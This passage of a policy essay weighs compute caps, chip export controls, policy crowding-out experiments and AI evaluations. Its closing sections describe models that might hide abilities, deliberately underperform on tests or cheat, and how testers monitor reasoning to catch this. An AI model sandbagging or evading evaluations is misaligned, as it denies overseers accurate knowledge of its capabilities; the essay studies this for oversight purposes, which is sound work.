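Legislators also face pressure to raise compute thresholds. The European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have "high-impact capabilities" and gives their developers extra duties. As frontier training runs grow, this threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising it makes sense if the law is meant to single out the leading developers, but it also lets through more of the models that a cap on dangerous capability is meant to stop.

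### Improving a model after training

Most current thresholds count only training compute, so they miss what a model gains from extra compute at inference. Developers increase that gain by training models to reason in steps, rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on science and maths tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that many thresholds written before these models appeared failed to cover them, although they were plainly at the frontier.

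Regulators could extend monitoring to inference, but that is a much bigger job. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. Barnett adds that if reaching a dangerous level takes a great deal of inference, only large data centres could supply it, and inspectors might already be monitoring those. For a while, this would protect against the uses that need the most inference. However, inference is quickly getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the price of a given level of performance fell between tenfold and a thousandfold a year. In another, the cost of solving problems fell about 25-fold a year on one maths benchmark and threefold on a harder one. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to compute.

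Other improvements after training also take little compute. A developer can fine-tune a model on good examples, give it a search tool, or write software that divides a task into parts. Epoch AI lists estimates that individual techniques of this kind each improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by between five and thirty. Nobody outside the companies can say how fast the combined gain is growing, because they publish little about their post-training compute. Some post-training, such as the large-scale reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, now takes substantial compute. A rule that counts all training would therefore catch more than one that counts only pre-training, but it would still miss the small refinements.

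Some evidence suggests that pre-training compute limits certain abilities more firmly than others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a ceiling, the highest score that developers could generally reach with current post-training. Ceilings fitted to older models also described newer ones on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the ceiling for a given amount of compute kept rising.

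This is the best evidence that a cap on pre-training could hold for years in some areas, though it is less reassuring about others. Post-training suits mathematics and much programming, including the kind used to break into computer networks, because a computer can check the answers. A cap might therefore limit a model's general knowledge for longer than its hacking ability.

### Distillation and small models

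Distillation works well because a stronger model's outputs are cleaner and more informative than ordinary internet text. An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute that went into BERT itself.

That omission matters for how a cap would work, because distillation can spread a capability with little compute only after somebody has trained the strong model. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation cannot take a developer beyond what models trained with up to that much compute can do. Under a worldwide cap, developers would therefore gradually run out of better models to copy. The draft treaty would still let them copy from existing models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which could quickly bring models below the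 cap close to the level of the old ones. After that, further gains would have to come from something other than distilling those models. A cap in one country has no such effect, because developers there can keep copying from foreign models as those get stronger.

Distillation is one reason small models have improved so fast. *Small models, big threats* examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Both findings rest largely on benchmarks, and developers can tune small models to do well on those without making them equally useful for other tasks.

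Some harms need so little compute that a compute limit never has a hold on them. *Small models, big threats* estimated the compute needed to generate text, images and audio for campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion, using historical cases to gauge their scale. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip that was not subject to export controls, would provide more than the highest estimate for any campaign. The study did not show that models of this size would make the campaigns succeed. It also measured ordinary uses, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customers' calls and training systems that recommend products. These took more compute than the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also block the ordinary uses.

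### Would a cap slow the research as well?

In the calculations so far, methods improve at the same speed with or without a cap. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might slow the improvements that make it less effective.

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), the analysis that Scher cites, covers 36 algorithmic innovations, about half of which needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Limiting researchers to the total compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36. Nine took almost no operations to develop because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of these needed many chips at once for testing. The study concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

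The count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of testing ideas at full scale, so the true requirements may have been higher. But researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully and look for ideas that take less of it to test. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap would slow research more than it would have in the past.

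The count also gives every innovation the same weight, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that their effects differ widely. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an earlier design. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the advantage was 352-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could account for, measured logarithmically. For small training runs, they could find less than a hundredfold gain in total between 2012 and 2023.

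A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, close to what Patel and Han measured in small models by a different method. If this rate holds for small clusters, a limit of 16 chips would lose its effect far more slowly than MIRI's figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They also note that an important innovation may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute might not recognise it.

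The two studies are compatible. Barnett's catalogue includes the transformer, whose inventors used one machine with eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. No cap under discussion would have prevented it. But most of its benefit came later, when companies used it in training runs that a cap would forbid. A compute limit may therefore do little to prevent new ideas but still reduce their benefit.

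It is uncertain how far one can rely on this, because Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and extrapolated more than ten-thousandfold in compute. They also found the large gains at scales well below 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap at that level would block only improvements that need larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as compute keeps growing, so capability stalls when compute stops growing. Even then, researchers with a fixed amount of compute might develop methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories do now.

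Data may be the bigger gap in the argument. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap. But much of the progress that Patel and Han measured came from filtering the same stock of web pages more cleverly, and those gains cannot continue forever.

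AI systems that do research could change all these rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating if neither chips nor human researchers increased. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency improves. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest improvement, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it doesn't show that a cap would fail. But it does point to a weakness in caps that apply only to training, since they let companies run as many AI researchers as their data centres can hold.

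### Four years of chip export controls

The longest real trial of a compute limit began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules aim to deny China computing power it could use for military or other dangerous purposes. They limit chip performance and also cover chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H800, to fit under the limits, but a revision in October 2023 restricted that chip too. Policy has wavered since. In April 2025 the government blocked another chip designed for China, the H20, but it reversed that decision in the summer, and in December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200.

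Enforcement has also had gaps. Ansari points out that the rules depend on officials being able to check who finally uses a chip, detect shipments diverted through other countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power abroad. The rules provide no means of doing any of this. The trial therefore tests an imperfectly enforced limit that changed several times, and most real limits would probably be similar.

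The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is still only four to eight months after four years of chip controls. That is much less than the multi-year lead one might expect from chips alone, but nobody knows how small the gap would have been without the controls. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was always the ban on advanced chips, not money.

People on both sides cite DeepSeek-V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, while Meta used 30.8 million on better chips to train a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better. This suggests that export controls cannot keep a capable company far from the frontier. But DeepSeek-V3 came out only five months after the Llama model, and an elevenfold reduction in five months would amount to more than 300-fold a year, which is higher than any serious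 estimate of general progress. Meta more likely trained Llama 3.1 inefficiently, and some people also doubt DeepSeek's figures.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, of copying from American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters (2026) cited an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers this copying the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps to explain how quickly DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, but not all of China's progress. Barnett's catalogue is evidence that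 independent research also played a role, since the chips already in China were probably enough to develop most of the methods it lists.

How much we can learn about other limits from the export controls depends on how much of China's progress comes from distilling American models. If distillation explains most of it, Chinese developers would slow down once American models stopped improving, and a worldwide cap would hold better than export controls have. If their own research explains most of it, stopping American companies would let China take the lead. The record so far gives good reason to doubt that one country can keep another years behind by restricting chips, but it is much weaker evidence about a limit that binds everyone.

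### How long could a worldwide cap last?

How long a compute cap works depends on the rate of progress and on the margin between the cap and the compute needed for the dangerous capability. Suppose governments adopt a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to prevent a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available at the time. The margin is a hundredfold, so the cap fails once methods need a hundred times less compute. The table shows how many years that would take for this margin and two others.

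| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold margin | Hundredfold margin | Ten-thousandfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 5.1 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20× | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

These figures assume that the rate stays constant, that inspectors find every large cluster, that nobody combines many small clusters for one large training run, and that users don't compensate for the limit on training by using more compute at inference. The figures are therefore closer to upper limits, unless the cap itself slows research. The margin is also unknown.

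Barnett is more pessimistic and expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. That timescale fits a cap with a small safety margin. A cap set at a third of the dangerous level of compute would last about six months if methods became ten times as efficient each year.

Restricting research could extend these times considerably. If a ban cut the rate of progress to a tenth, in line with the cautious end of Scher's guess about research effort, a cap with a hundredfold margin would last 20 years instead of two at the tenfold rate, and about 42 instead of four at the threefold rate. These figures are optimistic because researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of them would slow progress by less than nine-tenths, and AI systems could replace some of those who left.

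A worldwide cap with a hundredfold margin and no research restrictions would hold for two to four years, as a reasonable central estimate. It could hold for closer to ten years if the slow rates measured in small models also apply near the cap, or for much less time if AI systems speed up the research. A government that adopts such a cap should plan to have other protection in place within about two years.

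## Does adopting one measure make people neglect the others?

A government that adopts a compute cap will need other protections within a few years, so it matters whether the cap makes officials less likely to build them. Critics of single-lever strategies often assume that it does. They could be right for several reasons, and the reason affects when neglect would occur and what would prevent it.

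### Why one measure might displace another

The simplest explanation is that people come to believe the problem is solved. If voters think a cap on training runs will prevent a disaster, they see little reason to pay for testing as well. If this explanation is right, neglect should be worst where people most overrate the measure they already have, and accurate information about that measure's limits should reduce the neglect.

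Single-action bias doesn't require that belief. The psychologist Elke Weber came to the idea through surveys, begun in the late 1980s, that asked Illinois farmers about climate change. Some farmers wanted a government policy, some planned to change how they farmed, and others saw financial ways to adapt, but none considered doing several of these things. Weber proposes that a threat makes people anxious and any action relieves the anxiety, so they stop looking for more to do. If she is right, adopting either a strict or a mild measure first should reduce support for the other.

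Limited attention could cause neglect even among people who know the problem is unsolved and still worry about it. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue that changing the system and changing individual behaviour are compatible in principle but compete for the attention of the public and policymakers. Political capital, the goodwill and favours a politician can use to pass a law, is limited in a similar way. A minister who has spent two years negotiating a compute treaty may have none left for a law on company audits. More staff and parliamentary time would help. Telling people that the treaty is weak would not help much, because this kind of neglect doesn't depend on anyone overrating the treaty.

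Risk compensation affects what people do more than which policies they support. People who feel protected may take more risks, as when drivers of safer cars drive faster. An AI company whose model has passed an outside test might release it sooner or with fewer safeguards.

Institutions can also form around one metric. An agency created to enforce a compute threshold will hire people who understand chips, collect statistics on FLOP, and report its success in those terms. Companies adapt to the metric too, as Nvidia did when it designed a chip to fit just under the American export limits. This neglect would build up slowly and could continue after everyone involved knew the metric's faults. It would show up in budgets and job advertisements, but opinion surveys would probably miss it.

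### The carbon tax experiments

The closest experimental evidence comes from climate policy. In six experiments published in 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether offering people a mild policy makes them less willing to adopt a strict one. The mild policy was a green default, under which electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strict policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

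In Study 1A, 201 people recruited online read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second, including people who chose both policies. Since the second group could adopt the default without giving up the tax, the drop is evidence that the default crowded out support for the tax, and not just that people preferred the milder policy.

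The later experiments varied the policies, the order and the participants. Studies 3A, 3B and 4 compared people who decided on the strict policy first with people who decided on the default first.

| Study | Strict policy | Support without the default, or before it | Support with the default, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, ordinary description | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
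| 1B, costs emphasised | Carbon tax | 46% | 38% |
| 2, green default | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% |
| 2, retirement savings default | Carbon tax | 44% | 44% |
| 3A, green default | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 3A, retirement savings default | Higher social security tax | 59% | 41% |
| 3B, policy graduates, green default | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| 3B, policy graduates, retirement savings default | Higher social security tax | 64% | 54% |
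| 4, green default | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% |
| 4, green default described as having a small effect | Carbon tax | 70% | 72% |

Four of the drops were not statistically significant: both in Study 1B, the one for social security among policy graduates, and the ten-point drop in Study 4. Pooled across the climate experiments, the effect was clear but small, about 0.3 standard deviations.

In Study 2, a default aimed at the same problem as the carbon tax reduced support for the tax by 19 points, while a default that enrolled employees in a pension plan had no effect on that support. This shows that people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

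Study 3A counts against single-action bias. If any action relieved people's anxiety, those who had just decided on the tax should have cared less about the default. But 87% supported the default when it came after the tax, compared with 84% when it came first. Only the default, the milder policy, reduced support for the other.

The 641 participants in Study 3B were graduates of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, and 54% had worked in jobs that involved public policy. Support for the tax was still 17 points lower among those who considered the default first, and on average the graduates wrongly rated the default as more effective than the tax.

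Study 4 tested two remedies. When Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein told people that the default would have only a small effect on emissions, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the default first without that information. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes worked about as well. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the default.

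The belief that the problem is solved fits these results better than the other explanations do, but it is complicated by the finding that even people who knew the tax was more effective became less willing to adopt it once the default was available. The researchers suggest that people want to avoid the cost of the tax and use the default as an excuse. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Green Energy Nudges Come With a Hidden Cost* (2019), Hagmann says many people seem to treat such policies as substitutes for a carbon tax "instead of the complements they were always intended to be".

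### Replications and failures

Yagnaraman and Loewenstein later repeated the test in *The Role of Responsibility and Behavior Change on Support for Climate Policies*, a 2024 poster, and again found that the green default lowered support for a carbon tax, this time among 902 people. They also tested the effect of telling people about solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. They expected this to reduce support for the tax if they stressed that governments would do all the work and citizens would not have to change their behaviour. They found no effect among 999 people, or in a second experiment with 1,004 people that varied how the policy was described. An easy alternative therefore doesn't always reduce support for a costly one, even when both address the same problem.

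An independent team found no crowding out. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested 303 people in Iran, 308 Australian students and about 625 members of the Australian public. In the first experiment, people rated ten climate measures. Eight were changes in individual behaviour for some people and government policies for others. In the second experiment, people saw only one kind of measure or took a science quiz instead. In every sample, support for government policy was about the same whichever measures people had seen.

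This is a genuine null result, but the study did not closely replicate the carbon tax experiments. Ghasemi and colleagues asked people to rate lists of measures and then say how much they supported various policies. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked people to decide whether to adopt a particular tax when a particular alternative was also available, which is closer to what a legislator faces when considering two bills. The countries also differed, and earlier positive results came mainly from the United States.

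Other results collected by Ghasemi and colleagues are just as mixed. In one experiment, people who filled in a checklist of their energy-saving habits became less supportive of higher carbon taxes. In another, recalling past environmental actions lowered support for a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared and even reversed when people reflected on how those actions fitted their values.

Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviews this research and concludes that the effects are often small and that governments can avoid them. Raimi advises governments to be honest about how much a measure will achieve and to present it as one step towards a larger goal that also needs other policies. Raimi also recommends promoting measures that people see as similar to the strict policy, because crowding out is less likely between similar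 actions. That seems to contradict Study 2, in which only the related default crowded out support. Both findings can hold if people treat a mild measure as a substitute only when it addresses the same problem, and stop doing so once someone explains that both measures are needed.

### Do protected people take more risks?

Researchers have studied risk compensation mostly in health and safety, and the COVID-19 pandemic prompted many studies. In *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 papers on whether masks made people careless about other precautions and found no consistent evidence either way.

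The results depended partly on the method. In ten of thirteen laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone wearing a mask than from someone without one. In five of six field experiments, people kept at least as much distance when masks were in use. One laboratory experiment also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not an issue. Compared with that baseline, people moved away from the unmasked person but did not move closer to the masked one, so the difference found in other laboratory experiments may not mean that masks led people to stand closer.

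Some large studies outside the laboratory did find compensation. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from mobile devices to compare Americans' movements before and after states and counties ordered people to wear masks. After the orders, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether this outweighed the benefit of the masks.

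Compensation can also be briefer or less widespread than officials fear. Circumcision lowers men's risk of catching HIV from women, and health authorities worried that circumcised men would use condoms less. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* cites a pooled analysis of trials and other studies that found no increase in risky behaviour for at least two years. Some individual studies found possible increases, and researchers know less about how the men's partners respond.

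Even when people respond to a safeguard by taking more risk, the increase has to be large to cancel the safeguard's benefit. If a safeguard halves the chance of an accident and people then take 30% more risk, the chance still falls by 35%. They would have to take twice as much risk as before to return it to its original level.

The most relevant comparison for AI may be COVID testing, because a test provides information but no protection. Millest and colleagues describe a survey at two large American universities in which students who took part in testing also went to more risky events. Students who believed more strongly that testing reduced their risk attended more of these events. The survey can't show which caused which, since sociable students may have had more reason to get tested. In a randomised trial of antibody tests, people took about the same precautions after learning their results.

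An AI company also differs from a mask wearer, who bears some of the danger personally, because most of the harm from a catastrophe caused by its model would fall on other people. The company is restrained mainly by law, reputation and its own staff, and a test certificate could weaken all three by giving managers an answer to anyone who objects to a release. Risk compensation might therefore be stronger for AI evaluations than for masks, but this is an argument from incentives that appears not to have been tested directly.

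### Which AI measure plays the part of the carbon tax?

In the carbon tax experiments, a cheap, weak measure (the green default) reduced support for a costly, strong one (the tax). In Study 3A, adopting the tax left support for the default almost unchanged. That result doesn't support the usual worry about AI, which is that a compute cap, a costly measure meant to be strong, will displace evaluations and audits. The green default is better compared to a voluntary safety pledge and the carbon tax to a binding cap, so if the experiments apply to AI at all, they suggest that pledges may weaken support for caps.

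Research on voluntary business measures makes it more plausible that adopting one measure leads people to neglect others. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants how much they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described voluntary steps by companies, such as using 30% or 70% recycled plastic, and asked again. Modest voluntary steps reduced support for strict rules in all three groups.

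Most of the political benefit to companies came from acting together, even if they did little. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations based on the results, in which supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a shallow commitment, and 4% when it made a deep one. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

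AI companies have already made broad commitments of this kind in their risk-management plans, and the largest laboratories have also endorsed a slower pace. If voters and officials respond as they did with plastic packaging, these statements could reduce the demand for a binding limit, whether or not they change what companies do. But in another pair of studies from 2019, announcements of new corporate practices sometimes increased support for a law requiring those practices, depending on people's political views. A pledge to slow down may persuade the public that the danger is real, especially if it includes a call for a law, as some of the 2026 statements did.

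A compute measure can also be the cheaper option. A rule that companies must notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP costs them little and the public almost nothing. If voters hear that the government "regulates" such models, they may assume that the rule limits what companies can train. The reporting threshold could then displace a cap, although both measures govern compute. A measure's burden and the protection it provides therefore predict crowding out better than whether it concerns compute.

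Geoengineering may be a closer match for compute controls than the green default is, because governments would carry it out centrally by technical means and most citizens would not have to change their habits. The two geoengineering experiments found no loss of support for the carbon tax, which is some evidence that a central technical fix doesn't automatically make people stop supporting other measures. This evidence is limited because solar geoengineering is untested and could alter rainfall, so people may not have trusted it enough to rely on it. They might have more confidence in a compute cap backed by both Washington and Beijing.

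Participants in the climate experiments would have paid the carbon tax through higher prices, whereas a compute cap or testing requirements would mostly cost AI companies and their investors, at least at first. Voters would have less reason to use a mild alternative as an excuse to oppose these measures. Companies would have a strong reason to do so, as would politicians who depend on AI investment for growth. Experiments on the public may therefore understate the problem among the people who negotiate the rules.

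Finally, the remedy that worked for carbon is harder to apply to AI. Experts can estimate how much a green default would cut emissions, but nobody can say how much a compute cap or an evaluation reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Officials can still be specific about a measure's limits. A government introducing a compute cap could say that the cap does not affect existing models and may become much less effective within two to four years. If the carbon result also holds for AI, admitting these limits would reduce support for the cap only slightly.

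Putting the measures into one law is another possible remedy, since legislators would then have to remove the harder parts openly to adopt only the easy one. *Can Policy Packaging Help Overcome Pigouvian Tax Aversion?* tested this in a laboratory experiment with a tax and a subsidy meant to reduce demand for a harmful product. Support for the package equalled the average of support for its two parts. By the same rule, if 70% of people supported mandatory testing and 40% supported a compute cap, 55% would support a law containing both. The cap would gain the majority support it lacks alone, but the testing requirement would become easier to defeat.

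### What the evidence from AI shows

The most relevant AI survey is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which polled 1,007 likely American voters that June. Respondents favoured a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres likewise fell from 57% when the alternative was allowing them with no AI-specific rules to 38% when the alternative was allowing them with safety and security rules.

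The survey shows that most voters prefer standards to a ban, and that much of the support for a ban comes from people who dislike having no rules. Voters had to pick one option from each pair, so the milder option took support from the ban by design, and someone who wanted both standards and a ban had no way to say so. The survey therefore doesn't show that adopting standards would make anyone stop wanting a ban, even though the milder measure seems to displace the stricter one by a wider margin than in any of the carbon tax experiments.

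Other answers in the same survey suggest that many voters see the levers as compatible. Among Republicans, 72% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 72% supported export controls on AI software and hardware, so at least 44% supported both. Among Democrats, the figures were 72% and 61%, so at least 33% supported both. The true overlap is probably larger. But these figures don't show whether support for testing would fall once export controls were in force.

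Voters also preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. This is mildly reassuring about voluntary pledges, since most people don't consider them good enough when offered a binding alternative. In practice, though, pledges often come first, and companies then argue that a law is unnecessary.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people's trust in AI companies was linked to their support for stronger regulation, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for how risky they thought AI was. Trust may therefore matter mainly because it changes how much danger people see. If so, a convincing pledge that made AI seem safer could reduce support for regulation. However, the data are correlational, and the study didn't show participants any pledges.

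No known study examines how adopting one measure affects the money and staff devoted to others. Such a study would have to compare spending on evaluations and safety research before and after a government or company adopted a compute limit, and estimate what the spending would have been without the limit. Totals alone would be misleading because the whole field is growing. If spending on evaluations rose by 20% after the limit but would have risen by 50% without it, the limit crowded out some spending on evaluations even though the total grew.

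Some compute rules, such as the AI Futures Project's minimum share for safety research, would instead direct resources toward other measures. A company couldn't neglect safety research without breaking such a rule, but it could still neglect others, such as whistleblower protection. Companies have not yet tried these proposals at scale.

Nobody seems to have measured whether a legislative committee that passes a compute rule then spends less time on company governance or resilience. A fairer test would look at levers the law leaves out. Laws that use a compute threshold to trigger testing, for example, require evaluations, so they are a poor place to look for neglect of evaluations.

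The plans already described from advocates of compute limits include other measures. MIRI expects little from licensing and better defences, but this can't be a result of relying on its treaty, since no government has adopted the treaty. Published plans are weak evidence, though, because their writers know that critics will look for omissions. How advocates spend their money and their meetings with legislators would be better evidence, but no study of that has come to light either.

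### Studies that could settle it

A fairly cheap experiment could answer the question about public and official opinion. Researchers could repeat the carbon tax design with three AI measures: a voluntary pledge, mandatory testing and a compute cap. Participants would decide on them one at a time, in random order, and could adopt all three. If support for testing fell right after people adopted the cap, the usual worry would be right. If support for the cap fell right after people considered the pledge, and adopting the cap did not change support for testing, the carbon pattern would hold for AI.

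Researchers would need just under 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50%, which is about the size found in the weaker carbon experiments. With six possible orders, the study would need about 2,300 participants. Study 1B had about 200 people in each group, which may be why its drops of eight or nine points were statistically uncertain. Telling half the participants about each measure's limits would roughly double the required sample, but it would also test the most promising remedy. A separate sample of legislative staff would be more useful than a larger sample of the public.

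Effects on budgets and institutions would take longer to study. Researchers could record how much regulators and companies spend on each lever now, before more compute rules take effect, then compare places that adopt the rules early with places that adopt them late or not at all. Because there are only a handful of governments and frontier companies, this comparison could detect only a large shift. To test for risk compensation, researchers could check whether companies shorten their internal reviews or relax safeguards after an outside evaluator clears a model. Companies would need to keep records of those decisions and let outsiders see them.

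## Could evaluations carry the load instead?

Evaluations measure capability directly, whereas a compute cap limits only one input to it. If testers could reliably find out what each model can do, governments could leave compute uncapped and act only against models found to be dangerous. This would work only if the tests revealed a danger before it arrived.

### How testing would work as the main lever

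*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind the main AI companies' safety plans. Evaluators first work out how a model could cause serious harm, for example by breaking into an electricity company's network. They then choose a precursor capability that should appear before the dangerous one, such as the ability to break into a small, badly defended office network. They design tasks that require this precursor and try to get the model to complete them. If it succeeds, the developer stops training or holds back the release until adequate safeguards are in place.

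The dangerous ability needs a definition that testers can apply. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The rating also applies if the model, given only a broad goal, can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

The plan assumes that enough time passes between the early sign and the danger. How fast models improve gives a rough idea of how much time that is. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it succeeds at 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are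 improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 160 hours, and testers treat 40 hours as the early sign. The length of task it can complete must double twice between the two. If that length grows as fast as METR's time horizon, which is measured largely on software tasks, the two doublings would have taken 14 months at the old rate and take about seven now. Suppose also that the company tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards. In the worst case, the early sign appears the day after a test, and the safeguards are ready nine months later. That would be five months before the model becomes dangerous at the old rate, but almost two months after at the new one. Even continuous testing would leave only about five weeks to spare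 at the new rate.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict how large this gap is, or whether it exists. A model might gain the early ability and the dangerous one together if the same underlying improvement produces both. Hacking may be an example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Testers who watch only for signs specific to hacking could therefore miss the general gains that produce it.

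### What a failed test leaves open

Barnett and Thiergart make their fuller case against relying on tests in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). A model that completes a dangerous task has at least that much ability, but if it fails, testers learn only that their way of getting it to do the task didn't work. Both work at MIRI, which wants a treaty against large training runs.

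CyberSecEval 2, a hacking test, is one example of an evaluation that understated a model's ability. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of programming flaw. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

Even with the right method, a few failed test runs are weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could do. Suppose a model breaks into a certain network in 3% of attempts. Ten test runs would all fail 74% of the time, and the testers might well report that the model can't do it. An attacker who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Testers with enough time and computing power could fix this problem by running more tests, but more tests would not make up for a poor method.

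Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could work in principle against misuse. Testers only need to get more out of a model than attackers would, and the company can help by giving them a version without safety training or letting them retrain the model for dangerous tasks. That advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights.

They are more pessimistic about a model that pursues goals of its own. It might use abilities that no tester found, or deliberately do badly on a test. Retraining it on correct answers can bring out a hidden skill, but only where people already know those answers, which rules out attacks that no human has thought of.

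Tests therefore can't prove a model safe, but other levers don't necessarily do better. A compute cap, for example, doesn't put a lasting upper bound on capability either, though it can hold back abilities that nobody thought to test for.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. Regulators could halt development if the tests revealed danger or the defence was inadequate. But Barnett and Thiergart also think that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop frontier development at once, so the proposal comes close to the halt MIRI proposes.

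### Testing in 2026

Testers have made some progress since 2024 on detecting deliberate underperformance. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it had an AI review the model's written reasoning for signs of holding back. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The AI review also caught many cases of cheating.

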